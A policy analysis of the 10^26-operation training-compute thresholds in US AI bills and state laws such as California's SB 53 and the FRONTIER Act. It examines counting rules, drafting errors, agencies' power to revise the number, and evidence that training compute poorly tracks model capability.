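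A fixed megawatt threshold can stay useful for years in dealing with grid costs, because the utility has to supply the same power whatever the chips do with it. If Congress wanted to use the threshold to identify sites capable of frontier training, it would have to keep adjusting the number down as chips improved and up as training runs grew.

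## Training-compute limits for AI models in US bills and state laws

A megawatt test measures a site's size but doesn't identify the models trained there. Lawmakers who want to regulate models have mostly used training compute instead, and nearly all US laws and bills that do so apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The figure comes from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which used it as a stopgap.

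### Where 10^26 came from

The order set a reporting limit of 10^26 for models in general and a limit a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace both numbers with its own technical conditions but had not done so when Trump revoked the order.

The order does not explain why the limit is 10^26 operations. That number may have been chosen because it exempted the models already on the market in October 2023 but was low enough to cover the next generation. GPT-4 had taken about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so the limit was nearly five times as high. The number also fits the order's limit on the speed of computing clusters, and a round power of ten makes sense for a quantity that outsiders can often estimate only roughly.

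The next generation of models has since arrived, and Epoch AI projects that around 30 models will be above the limit of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. The trend implies frontier training compute of about 3 × 10^27 operations in December 2026, which is 30 times the limit. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the limit will be 1% of the frontier by about September 2027.

Far more companies can now train a model with 10^26 operations than could in 2023. Such a training run takes about 14,600 H100 chips running for 100 days, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization. Colossus 1 had nearly seven times that many chips in January 2025.

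### California and New York

California lawmakers borrowed the figure for SB 1047, a 2024 bill whose final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. It dropped the cost test for models but kept the compute threshold, defining a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers with large revenues have the heaviest duties. Newsom's objection applies to this law too, but a poorly chosen threshold does less damage here because SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

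New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test much like SB 1047's, combining a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million. The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law keeps the 10^26 threshold, replaces the cost test with a revenue test like California's, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

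### The same number in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set the training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory Energy Department testing program. Developers whose systems cross the threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market. This is a much heavier burden than a reporting duty, so an error in the threshold would matter more.

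In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that used the same figure. The draft also covered the workforce, AI literacy and international standards, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's rules for frontier models as the most important part for many developers. Obernolte and Trahan then turned those rules into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). They introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

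The FRONTIER Act uses much the same basic definitions as California's law. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when deploying a new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Further duties depend on revenue and spending. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

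Unlike Biden's order, California's law and the FRONTIER Act have no separate, lower limit for biology models. A model trained only on DNA would probably not count as a foundation model under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill requires broad training data, general outputs and adaptability to a wide range of tasks.

### Which operations count

Whether a model exceeds the limit depends on which work counts toward the total. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Leaving this out would miss a growing share of the work, such as DeepSeek's 20% after pre-training.

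But reinforcement learning includes two kinds of computation. The model first has to generate its attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Learning from them takes about six more. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run of a model with 200 billion active parameters, and then has it generate and learn from 20 trillion tokens:

- original run: 7.0 × 10^25
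- generating the attempts: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 0.8 × 10^25
- learning from them: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The total is 1.02 × 10^26, slightly over the limit. If the developer leaves out the generated attempts because they look like inference, the total is 9.4 × 10^25, and the model falls below the limit. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems broad enough to include the attempts, since the learning cannot happen without them. It is less clear whether the bill covers data that another model generated before training began.

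A training run's total also depends on how operations are counted. The 2024 reporting proposal counted a multiply-add step as two operations, but the FRONTIER Act has no rule for counting it. A developer who counted it as one would report half the usual total, so a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would appear to be under the limit.

Compute used to train an earlier model also counts toward the total. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and updates it every three months with another 5 × 10^24, the fourth update brings the total to exactly 10^26 and the fifth exceeds that threshold. The fifth update may be no more significant than the previous four, but it makes the product a frontier model. Without a cumulative rule, however, a developer could divide a large training run into stages and call each stage a new model.

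### A model built on another company's model

Cumulative compute is harder to count when different companies train the same model. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a startup then adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, although neither company performed that many itself.

The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" along with "the original training run". It does not require the same company to have done both, so the startup's product is probably a frontier model. The bill is less clear about whether the startup is a frontier developer. It defines one as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications for frontier models. That quantity could mean the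 total computing power used to train the model or only the startup's share.

In a second example, the original model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and the startup fine-tunes it for legal work with only 10^21. Eight H100s could do that fine-tuning in about 44 hours at 40% utilization. If the threshold applies to the model's total compute, a firm with one server becomes a frontier developer and faces penalties designed for the largest laboratories.

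Courts usually avoid readings that make words redundant, which helps the startup. If modifying a frontier model were enough to make someone a frontier developer, the bill's definition of a developer would not need the phrase about computing power. California's definition of a frontier developer is clearer because it refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that it concerns the developer's own work.

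That reading protects the small firm in the second example, but in the first it leaves nobody responsible as a frontier developer for a finished model that is over the limit. Two companies under common ownership might exploit this by having one train a model to just below 10^26 and the other finish it. The FRONTIER Act combines affiliates' revenue and spending for its higher tiers, but it has no such rule for their training compute.

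SB 1047 took a more practical approach, treating a modified version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The legal startup would have been far below those limits. A company that put a large amount of new training into someone else's frontier model would have been responsible for the result. The first example would still have escaped the rule, because the original model was below 10^26 operations. A good rule would therefore need both a separate limit for modifications and a way to count work that companies deliberately split.

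### Why "initiated" matters

California's law and the FRONTIER Act cover developers that have "initiated" training of a frontier model, as well as those that have finished. Otherwise, a company training its first frontier model would have no duty to report stolen weights or dangerous behavior in tests until training ended. Biden's order went further and asked for information from companies that showed an intent to develop such a model.

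The difference affects deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer in the higher tiers must publish a safety framework within 90 days of first qualifying or within a year of the law's enactment, whichever is later. Suppose the law is more than a year old and a company that already meets the revenue and spending tests starts its first frontier training run. The run takes 100 days and uses 5 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate.

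| When the company becomes a frontier developer | Day it qualifies | Framework due |
|---|---|---|
| When training starts | 0 | Day 90 |
| When the run passes 10^26 operations | 20 | Day 110 |
| When training ends | 100 | Day 190 |

Only the first approach gets the framework published before training is over.

The FRONTIER Act may not achieve this, however, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On day 10 of the run, the model has not passed that threshold, so it is not yet a frontier model. California's law addresses this by including the computing power a developer "intends to use", but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent phrase. A company that abandoned its run at 6 × 10^25 operations could argue that it never initiated the training of a frontier model.

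A court would probably look at the company's plans, since "initiated" would otherwise add very little. But even if the company already counted as a frontier developer, it might not have to report a theft of the weights on day 10, because the incident-reporting duty covers theft of "the model weights of a frontier model" and the model might not yet be one. The secretary of commerce's power to halt the development of a frontier model in an emergency has the same problem. Adding "or that the developer intends to train" to the definition of a frontier model would fix both.

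### Drafting errors in the posted text

The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office gives the limit as 10²⁶ operations, but text copied from the sponsors' posted file of the bill reads "10✖26". Taken literally, that is 260 operations, which every foundation model exceeds in training.

The symbol may be a fault in the file. The blank lines for the bill number and committee copy as rows of the letter "l", so the file's stored characters do not always match what the page was meant to show. The file is also dated July 22, a day before the bill was introduced. Confirming a drafting error would therefore require checking the official introduced version.

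Even if the symbol were in the official text, a court would be very unlikely to enforce a limit of 260. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously disregarded misplaced quotation marks that would have changed which law Congress had repealed, because the rest of the statute made the mistake obvious. But exponents are easy to lose when text is copied without its formatting, which turns 10²⁶ into 1026. Congress could avoid the problem by also writing the number in words, as "10 to the 26th power".

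The cross-reference errors are harder to explain as a problem with the file. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications in "subsection (l)", but the posted text numbers its definitions, and "frontier model" is paragraph (12). L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, and all the other references follow the same pattern, with subsections (k), (o), (p), (t) and (v) matching paragraphs 11, 15, 16, 20 and 22. Someone evidently changed the letters to numbers without updating the references. Readers can work out what each reference means, so the error is probably harmless.

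A mistake in substance is more dangerous because a court may not be sure it is a mistake. The FRONTIER Act adds the computing used for any "other substantial modification" to a model's total. But it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, which involves no training. The definition is also circular, because it applies only to frontier models, and the total is supposed to determine whether a model is one.

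California's law avoids this by referring to "other material modifications" without tying the phrase to deployment. The FRONTIER Act uses "material modification" for changes to a company's safety framework, which may be why its drafters needed another term here. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning still count because the bill names them separately. But a developer using a newer technique that fits neither description could argue that the work changed the model's parameters, not its deployment, and so should not count.

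The definition of an affiliate could also create a loophole. It describes companies that control one another "through an intermediary", while such definitions commonly cover direct control as well. A parent company that directly owns a laboratory might claim that it is not an affiliate and that its revenue does not count toward the higher tiers.

The Supreme Court does not always correct drafting errors like these. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), Congress had apparently dropped some words from a bankruptcy law by accident. The remaining text was ungrammatical but still had a plain meaning, so the Court applied it as written and left any correction to Congress. The affiliate definition is more like the text in *Lamie* than the misplaced quotation marks, because it makes sense as written.

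### Who may change the number

Biden's order let the Commerce Department replace the threshold of 10^26 operations with other technical conditions and keep revising them. Statutes and bills have given agencies less freedom to change the thresholds.

| Text | Who acts | What it takes to change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce Department | New technical conditions, higher or lower |
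| California's SB 53 | State Department of Technology | Annual recommendations from 2027, then a new state law |
| S. 5616 (expired) | Secretary of commerce | Recommendations at least every two years, then a new federal law |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | A new definition, then a joint resolution of Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | A regulation, but only to raise the number |

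The joint resolution in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has to pass the House and Senate and go to the president, just as a bill does. Congress cannot simplify the process by letting one chamber approve or reject a change, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must use the full procedure when it alters people's legal rights or duties. The bill's modest practical advantage over S. 5616 is that lawmakers would have a finished definition to vote on.

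The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary raise the thresholds without Congress. The under secretary would review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. A regulation raising a threshold would take effect at least 180 days after its final publication. If the first increase took effect two and a half years after enactment, and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the compute used to train frontier models would have grown about 56-fold by then.

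Setting the limit in dollars can avoid depending on officials to update it. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, covers systems whose training would cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, with a separate revenue test for operators that offer them to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. If hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar a year later, the same money buys 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The number of operations allowed under the dollar limit therefore rises without an amendment, although the limit doesn't account for better algorithms.

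### A limit that can only rise

Better algorithms are the main problem with the FRONTIER Act's one-way power. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take a third as many next year, while the largest training runs keep growing.

| December | Largest run, growing fivefold a year | Operations to match a 10^26 model of December 2026 |
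|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10^27 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 7.5 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 3.8 × 10^29 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The limit has to rise in line with the second column to keep up with the newest models, but fall in line with the third to keep covering a particular dangerous ability.

The FRONTIER Act mostly targets dangerous abilities. It defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a model could contribute to, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. Those amounts don't change as other models become more advanced. The bill requires the under secretary to set the limit so that it covers the models and developers that present such risks, taking "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. If officials find that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations can help someone build a biological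 weapon, the under secretary would have reason to lower the limit under that requirement but has no power to do so.

An increase may also be hard to undo. The under secretary might raise the limit to 10^27 and then learn that a model trained with 3 × 10^26 is dangerous. Repealing the increase would lower the limit, and a developer could argue that a power to "increase" the limit does not include lowering it. A careful official might therefore avoid raising the limit even when most models near it seemed harmless.

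The emergency power depends on the same compute limit. The secretary of commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a model below the limit is not a frontier model. Raising the limit to spare smaller developers some paperwork would also exempt their models from emergency orders. Congress could avoid this by giving the emergency power a lower limit or none.

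Letting officials raise the number but not lower it would assure small developers that no agency could suddenly bring them under a law with fines of $1 million a day, and elected lawmakers would have to vote for any expansion. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also gives some support to increases. For weapons, it counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", so a model might present less risk under the definition as the same help became easier to find elsewhere. But a model's help does not stop counting just because another foundation model offers it too, and other models are the most likely way for such help to spread.

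A limited power to raise or lower the compute threshold would address much of the concern about small developers. Congress could, for example, let the under secretary lower the threshold by no more than a factor of ten, with a year's notice and a published finding that the newly covered models posed a catastrophic risk.

### Delegation and *Loper Bright*

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but the Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to let an official change a number in a statute if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which the Court upheld a very similar power. Congress had set import duties and let the president raise or lower them by up to half to offset differences in production costs at home and abroad.

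In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers objected that Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission decide how much to collect from telephone companies for a subsidy fund without setting a rate or a maximum. The Court ruled 6–3 that the statute did not need a numerical cap because it described the fund's purpose and whom the fund should serve. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary a purpose and a list of factors to consider, which under current law would probably be enough to support a power to lower the limit as well as raise it. However, several justices want a stricter test, and they would be more troubled by a regulation that put new companies at risk of penalties than by one that released companies from the law.

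An agency without such a power cannot change the number, even for good reasons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rewrite a clear number in the law. The agency had applied air pollution permit rules to greenhouse gases. The statute covered sources that emitted 100 or 250 tons a year, which made sense for ordinary pollutants but would have included huge numbers of small buildings that emit carbon dioxide, so the agency substituted a limit of 100,000 tons. An agency enforcing a fixed 10^26 threshold would be in the same position if the figure became absurdly low.

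*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects ambiguous terms in a statute more than explicit numbers. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can find an agency's view persuasive, but they do not have to accept it.

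The Court left Congress able to give agencies more say by expressly authorizing them in a statute to define a term or fill in details. Judges then ask whether the agency stayed within that authority and explained its decision properly, so it matters which gaps a bill assigns to the regulator. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to write criteria for substantial modifications and allows increases in the thresholds. It contains no similar instruction on how to count operations or how to treat work by an earlier developer. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow" in its summary.

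The startup that improved another company's model would therefore need a court to decide whether it was a frontier developer. The under secretary could publish an opinion, but a judge could disagree with it years later. A court would also have to decide whether the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning counts toward the total. One sentence authorizing the under secretary to set rules for measuring training compute would let an agency with technical staff settle these questions in advance.

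Congress has to write that sentence carefully, because a power to decide how to measure training compute could become a power to move the limit. Counting fewer kinds of work has the same effect as raising the number. A court would probably reject a method that excluded reinforcement learning, because the FRONTIER Act expressly includes it. The court would have less reason to reject a rule on how to count generated attempts or multiply-add steps.

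*Loper Bright* interprets the federal law on judicial review of agencies, so it does not control how California's or New York's courts review their own regulators' decisions. State and federal courts could therefore give different meanings to a phrase that appears in both SB 53 and a federal statute.

### The November 2026 revision

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Ten days later, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the text was still unreleased. The new version's exact symbols, cross-references and definitions are therefore unsettled, and only the July bill has statutory wording to analyze. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally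 joined the revision.

The main announced change to the July bill would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law. The July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting, and its original summary lists the California and New York laws among its targets.

This could reduce the harm from a federal limit that only rises. Suppose the under secretary raised the threshold to 10^27. The July bill might then impose no duties on a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, while also blocking California's rules on the same subject. If the revised text treats a lower threshold as "more protective", California could keep requiring that developer to report incidents.

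The same article describes a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, that could limit compute differently. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, require companies to set and keep to bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is an obvious input. The bills that use 10^26 let a company train a model of any size if it accepts the duties that follow, whereas a bound under the SAFE AI Act could prohibit training above a set amount of compute.

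## What computing power fails to measure

Laws that use the 10^26 threshold rely on training compute as a guide to what a model can do. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a broad link between the two. But two models of similar ability can differ about tenfold in training compute, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler made the case for compute thresholds in 2024, when few scholars had studied them. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers add training compute. Models with fewer errors tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and their failures can affect more people because more people depend on them.

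Compute also has practical advantages as a measure. Developers can estimate a training run's total in advance, so they can protect the weights from the first day. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a threshold at that level spares startups and universities without anyone having to examine their finances.

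They compare a compute threshold to the way the Environmental Protection Agency screens for pollution. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and makes a full assessment only if it does. A compute threshold would serve as the first check.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk because compute is only loosely linked to prediction errors, prediction errors to abilities, and abilities to risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Heim and Koessler expected any further weakening of the relationship between compute and risk to be gradual.

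### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better training methods and data let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by combining 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since Meta trained each generation with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On average they found

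capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The formula also implies that ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to a model's score, which is what better methods add in about 16 months.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave central estimates of four-, five- and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Other estimates also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two- and fiftyfold.

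The table applies three of these rates to the threshold in Biden's October 2023 order. It shows how much compute a developer would need in December 2026 to match what 10^26 operations could have achieved when he signed it. The chip counts assume 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization.

| Annual improvement | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Operations needed in December 2026 | H100s for a 100-day run |
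|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.3 × 10^24 | 485 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 3.9 × 10^23 | 57 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7.9 × 10^22 | 12 |

The first column of results is more trustworthy than the other two, which extrapolate the rates over three years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher estimate by tracking the model that reaches each capability level with the least training compute. Extrapolating that sixtyfold annual rate from October 2023 implies that one H100 could now do the job in under five days, which is not believable.

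Small developers may also gain less than the averages suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models using old and new methods. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Most of the other changes they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. On this evidence, much of the measured progress is available only to developers who are also adding compute, so a developer with a cluster of 12 or 57 chips would not benefit from it.

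Their experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and they extrapolated the results to 10^23. They also left out improvements from training after the main run and only roughly estimated the effect of better data, which Ho thinks explains a large share of the progress. Taken together, the evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in one to two years, at least for well-resourced developers. A fixed threshold that matched a particular ability when a law passed would therefore be about ten times too high one to two years later.

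### The falling price of an answer

The rate is even faster when measured by the cost of using models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) compared the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates. Across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, they found that this cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

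In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for an average of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. This was unusually fast; at the average rate, the drop would have been about 47-fold. Prices fall 75-fold a year when an ability is new but only 4.7-fold a year after two years, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

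The 13-fold figure does not belong in the table above because it measures the price of running a model, which also reflects cheaper chips, more efficient serving and changes in profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a smaller decline of five- to tenfold a year and attributed only about threefold to better algorithms.

Price matters to a law about misuse because cheaper answers make a capability available to more people, but training compute does not measure price. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less.

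### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a smaller model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. The student can learn in days what the teacher learned through months of trial and error.

How closely a student model matches its teacher depends on the student's size and the test's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, with students built on smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a standard set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3% and a student with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8%. On harder competition problems, R1 scored 79.8%, the same student scored 55.5%, and a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

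About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to train a smaller "student" model by distillation. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the usual formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24, around 5,000 times as many. The student's total should also include the operations used to train its base model, but researchers normally leave out those used to train the teacher.

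Leaving out the teacher's compute makes a good student look much less capable than it is, but including it would not fix the measurement. All of R1's students would then have totals above 4 × 10^24 operations, so even the one that fails most of the hard problems would look as capable as R1.

Distillation has limits. Student models tend to be worse than their teachers at recalling facts, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller could keep its teacher's full range of abilities. He guesses that developers can get close to a broad set of frontier abilities with several times less compute. A student also can't be trained until its teacher exists, so lawmakers worried about abilities nobody has seen before can concentrate on the teachers. Students matter just as much when the concern is one known ability.

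### More training after the main run, and longer answers

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, they found much more effective ways to use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. Epoch AI calls this a rough figure that varies between benchmarks.

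A developer might once have used 2 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for later stages. With the new techniques, the developer might need only 2 × 10^25 for pre-training and the same 2 × 10^24 afterward. The total would fall from 2.02 × 10^26, about twice the usual US threshold, to 2.2 × 10^25, less than a quarter of it. This ninefold drop occurs even under a law that counts every stage, as California's does. Heim and Koessler had expected a gradual shift, but the change came in one step, within months of their paper.

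This particular gain took little compute because reinforcement learning started from such a small base. By one estimate, that compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that began at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further growth would then raise total training compute as quickly as growth in pre-training used to. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start rising again.

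Many of the models trained this way also reason at length before they answer. A model with 200 billion active parameters performs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 operations and a 100,000-token answer takes a hundred times as many. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, even though the training compute is the same for both. Ho and colleagues therefore list reasoning models' scores with a setting for how much reasoning each model was allowed.

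Extra computing at this stage is also hard to capture with a speed threshold for data centers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which a count of operations per second does not measure.

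### Stronger models that took less compute

In several cases, these changes have made a model trained with less compute more capable than one trained with more. The table combines capability scores from Ho and colleagues with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The compute figures for GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are derived from Epoch AI's comparisons with Grok 4 or GPT-4.

| Model | Capability score | Training compute |
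|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | about 10^26 |
| o3 | 2.51 | under 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | under 6.3 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | very likely more than GPT-5 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

OpenAI's o3 scores the same as Grok 4 but took at most about an eighth of the compute to train. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover Grok 4 but not o3. GPT-5, the strongest model in the table, is so close to the threshold that outsiders cannot tell whether it is above or below. GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5 but scores well below it, and also below Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

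A single score can also hide differences between abilities. GPT-4.5 ranks above Anthropic's October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, on the combined scale. But in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding, which may be the ability that matters most for a law concerned with cyberattacks.

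Compute still matters. Across the whole set of models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose with the logarithm of training compute. In an essay on competition between laboratories, Ho concludes that copying, distillation and clever methods probably cannot make up for having a tenth of a rival's total computing budget. But that budget includes experiments, while the legal thresholds count only the computing that goes into a particular model. A developer may need an enormous amount of computing to discover an efficient method and then fairly little to use it.

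### Ordinary models above the threshold

A compute threshold can also err by covering models that are no longer remarkable. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat the best models from competing laboratories. Such cases will become common if the threshold stays fixed while large training runs become routine.

Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, which is next month. Laboratories publish so few training figures that any public count will be a minimum, but the projection is plausible because models passed 10^25 operations at a similar pace. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI count of over 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, about 27 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, an early model above that threshold. If the projection for 10^26 is right, the number of models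 above it will reach 30 about 23 months after the first one.

Forecasts for the strongest models were less accurate. Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, a rate that would have produced a 56-fold increase in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most state-of-the-art models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Each numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue that pattern, but it used about a tenth of that. A forecast can therefore correctly predict how many models will pass a threshold even if it is wrong about which ones.

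The cost of passing the threshold is falling too. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fall accordingly, the training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $8 million by the start of 2030, when Epoch AI projects there will be over 200 models above 10^26. Many of their developers will be ordinary companies, so Heim and Koessler's argument that the threshold spares small firms will be much weaker. Meanwhile, the *International AI Safety Report* calculates that the largest runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute in 2030 as they do today if growth continues at fivefold a year.

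### Hooker's criticism

According to Heim and Koessler, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned in a 2024 paper whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They agreed that she had identified real challenges but thought she had overlooked compute's practical advantages, misjudged what thresholds are for and described existing regulations inaccurately. In their view, a first filter only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look.

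Later evidence supports Hooker's criticism of compute as a measure. One model can match another's score with an eighth of the compute, and the compute needed for a fixed ability may fall tenfold in a year or two. Heim and Koessler have a good answer to half of the problem, the case where a threshold covers an ordinary model. The developer can test the model and the regulator can drop any safeguards that prove unnecessary, so the mistake wastes some time and money.

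Heim and Koessler's answer does not work for capable models below the compute threshold, because nobody tests a model that the filter has let through. The more of these models the filter misses, the less the quality of the later tests matters. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they look to other kinds of regulation to address part of the problem. That would help with a specialized biology model if there were a separate rule for biology. It is less helpful for a general model like o3, which is the kind of model a compute threshold is meant to identify.

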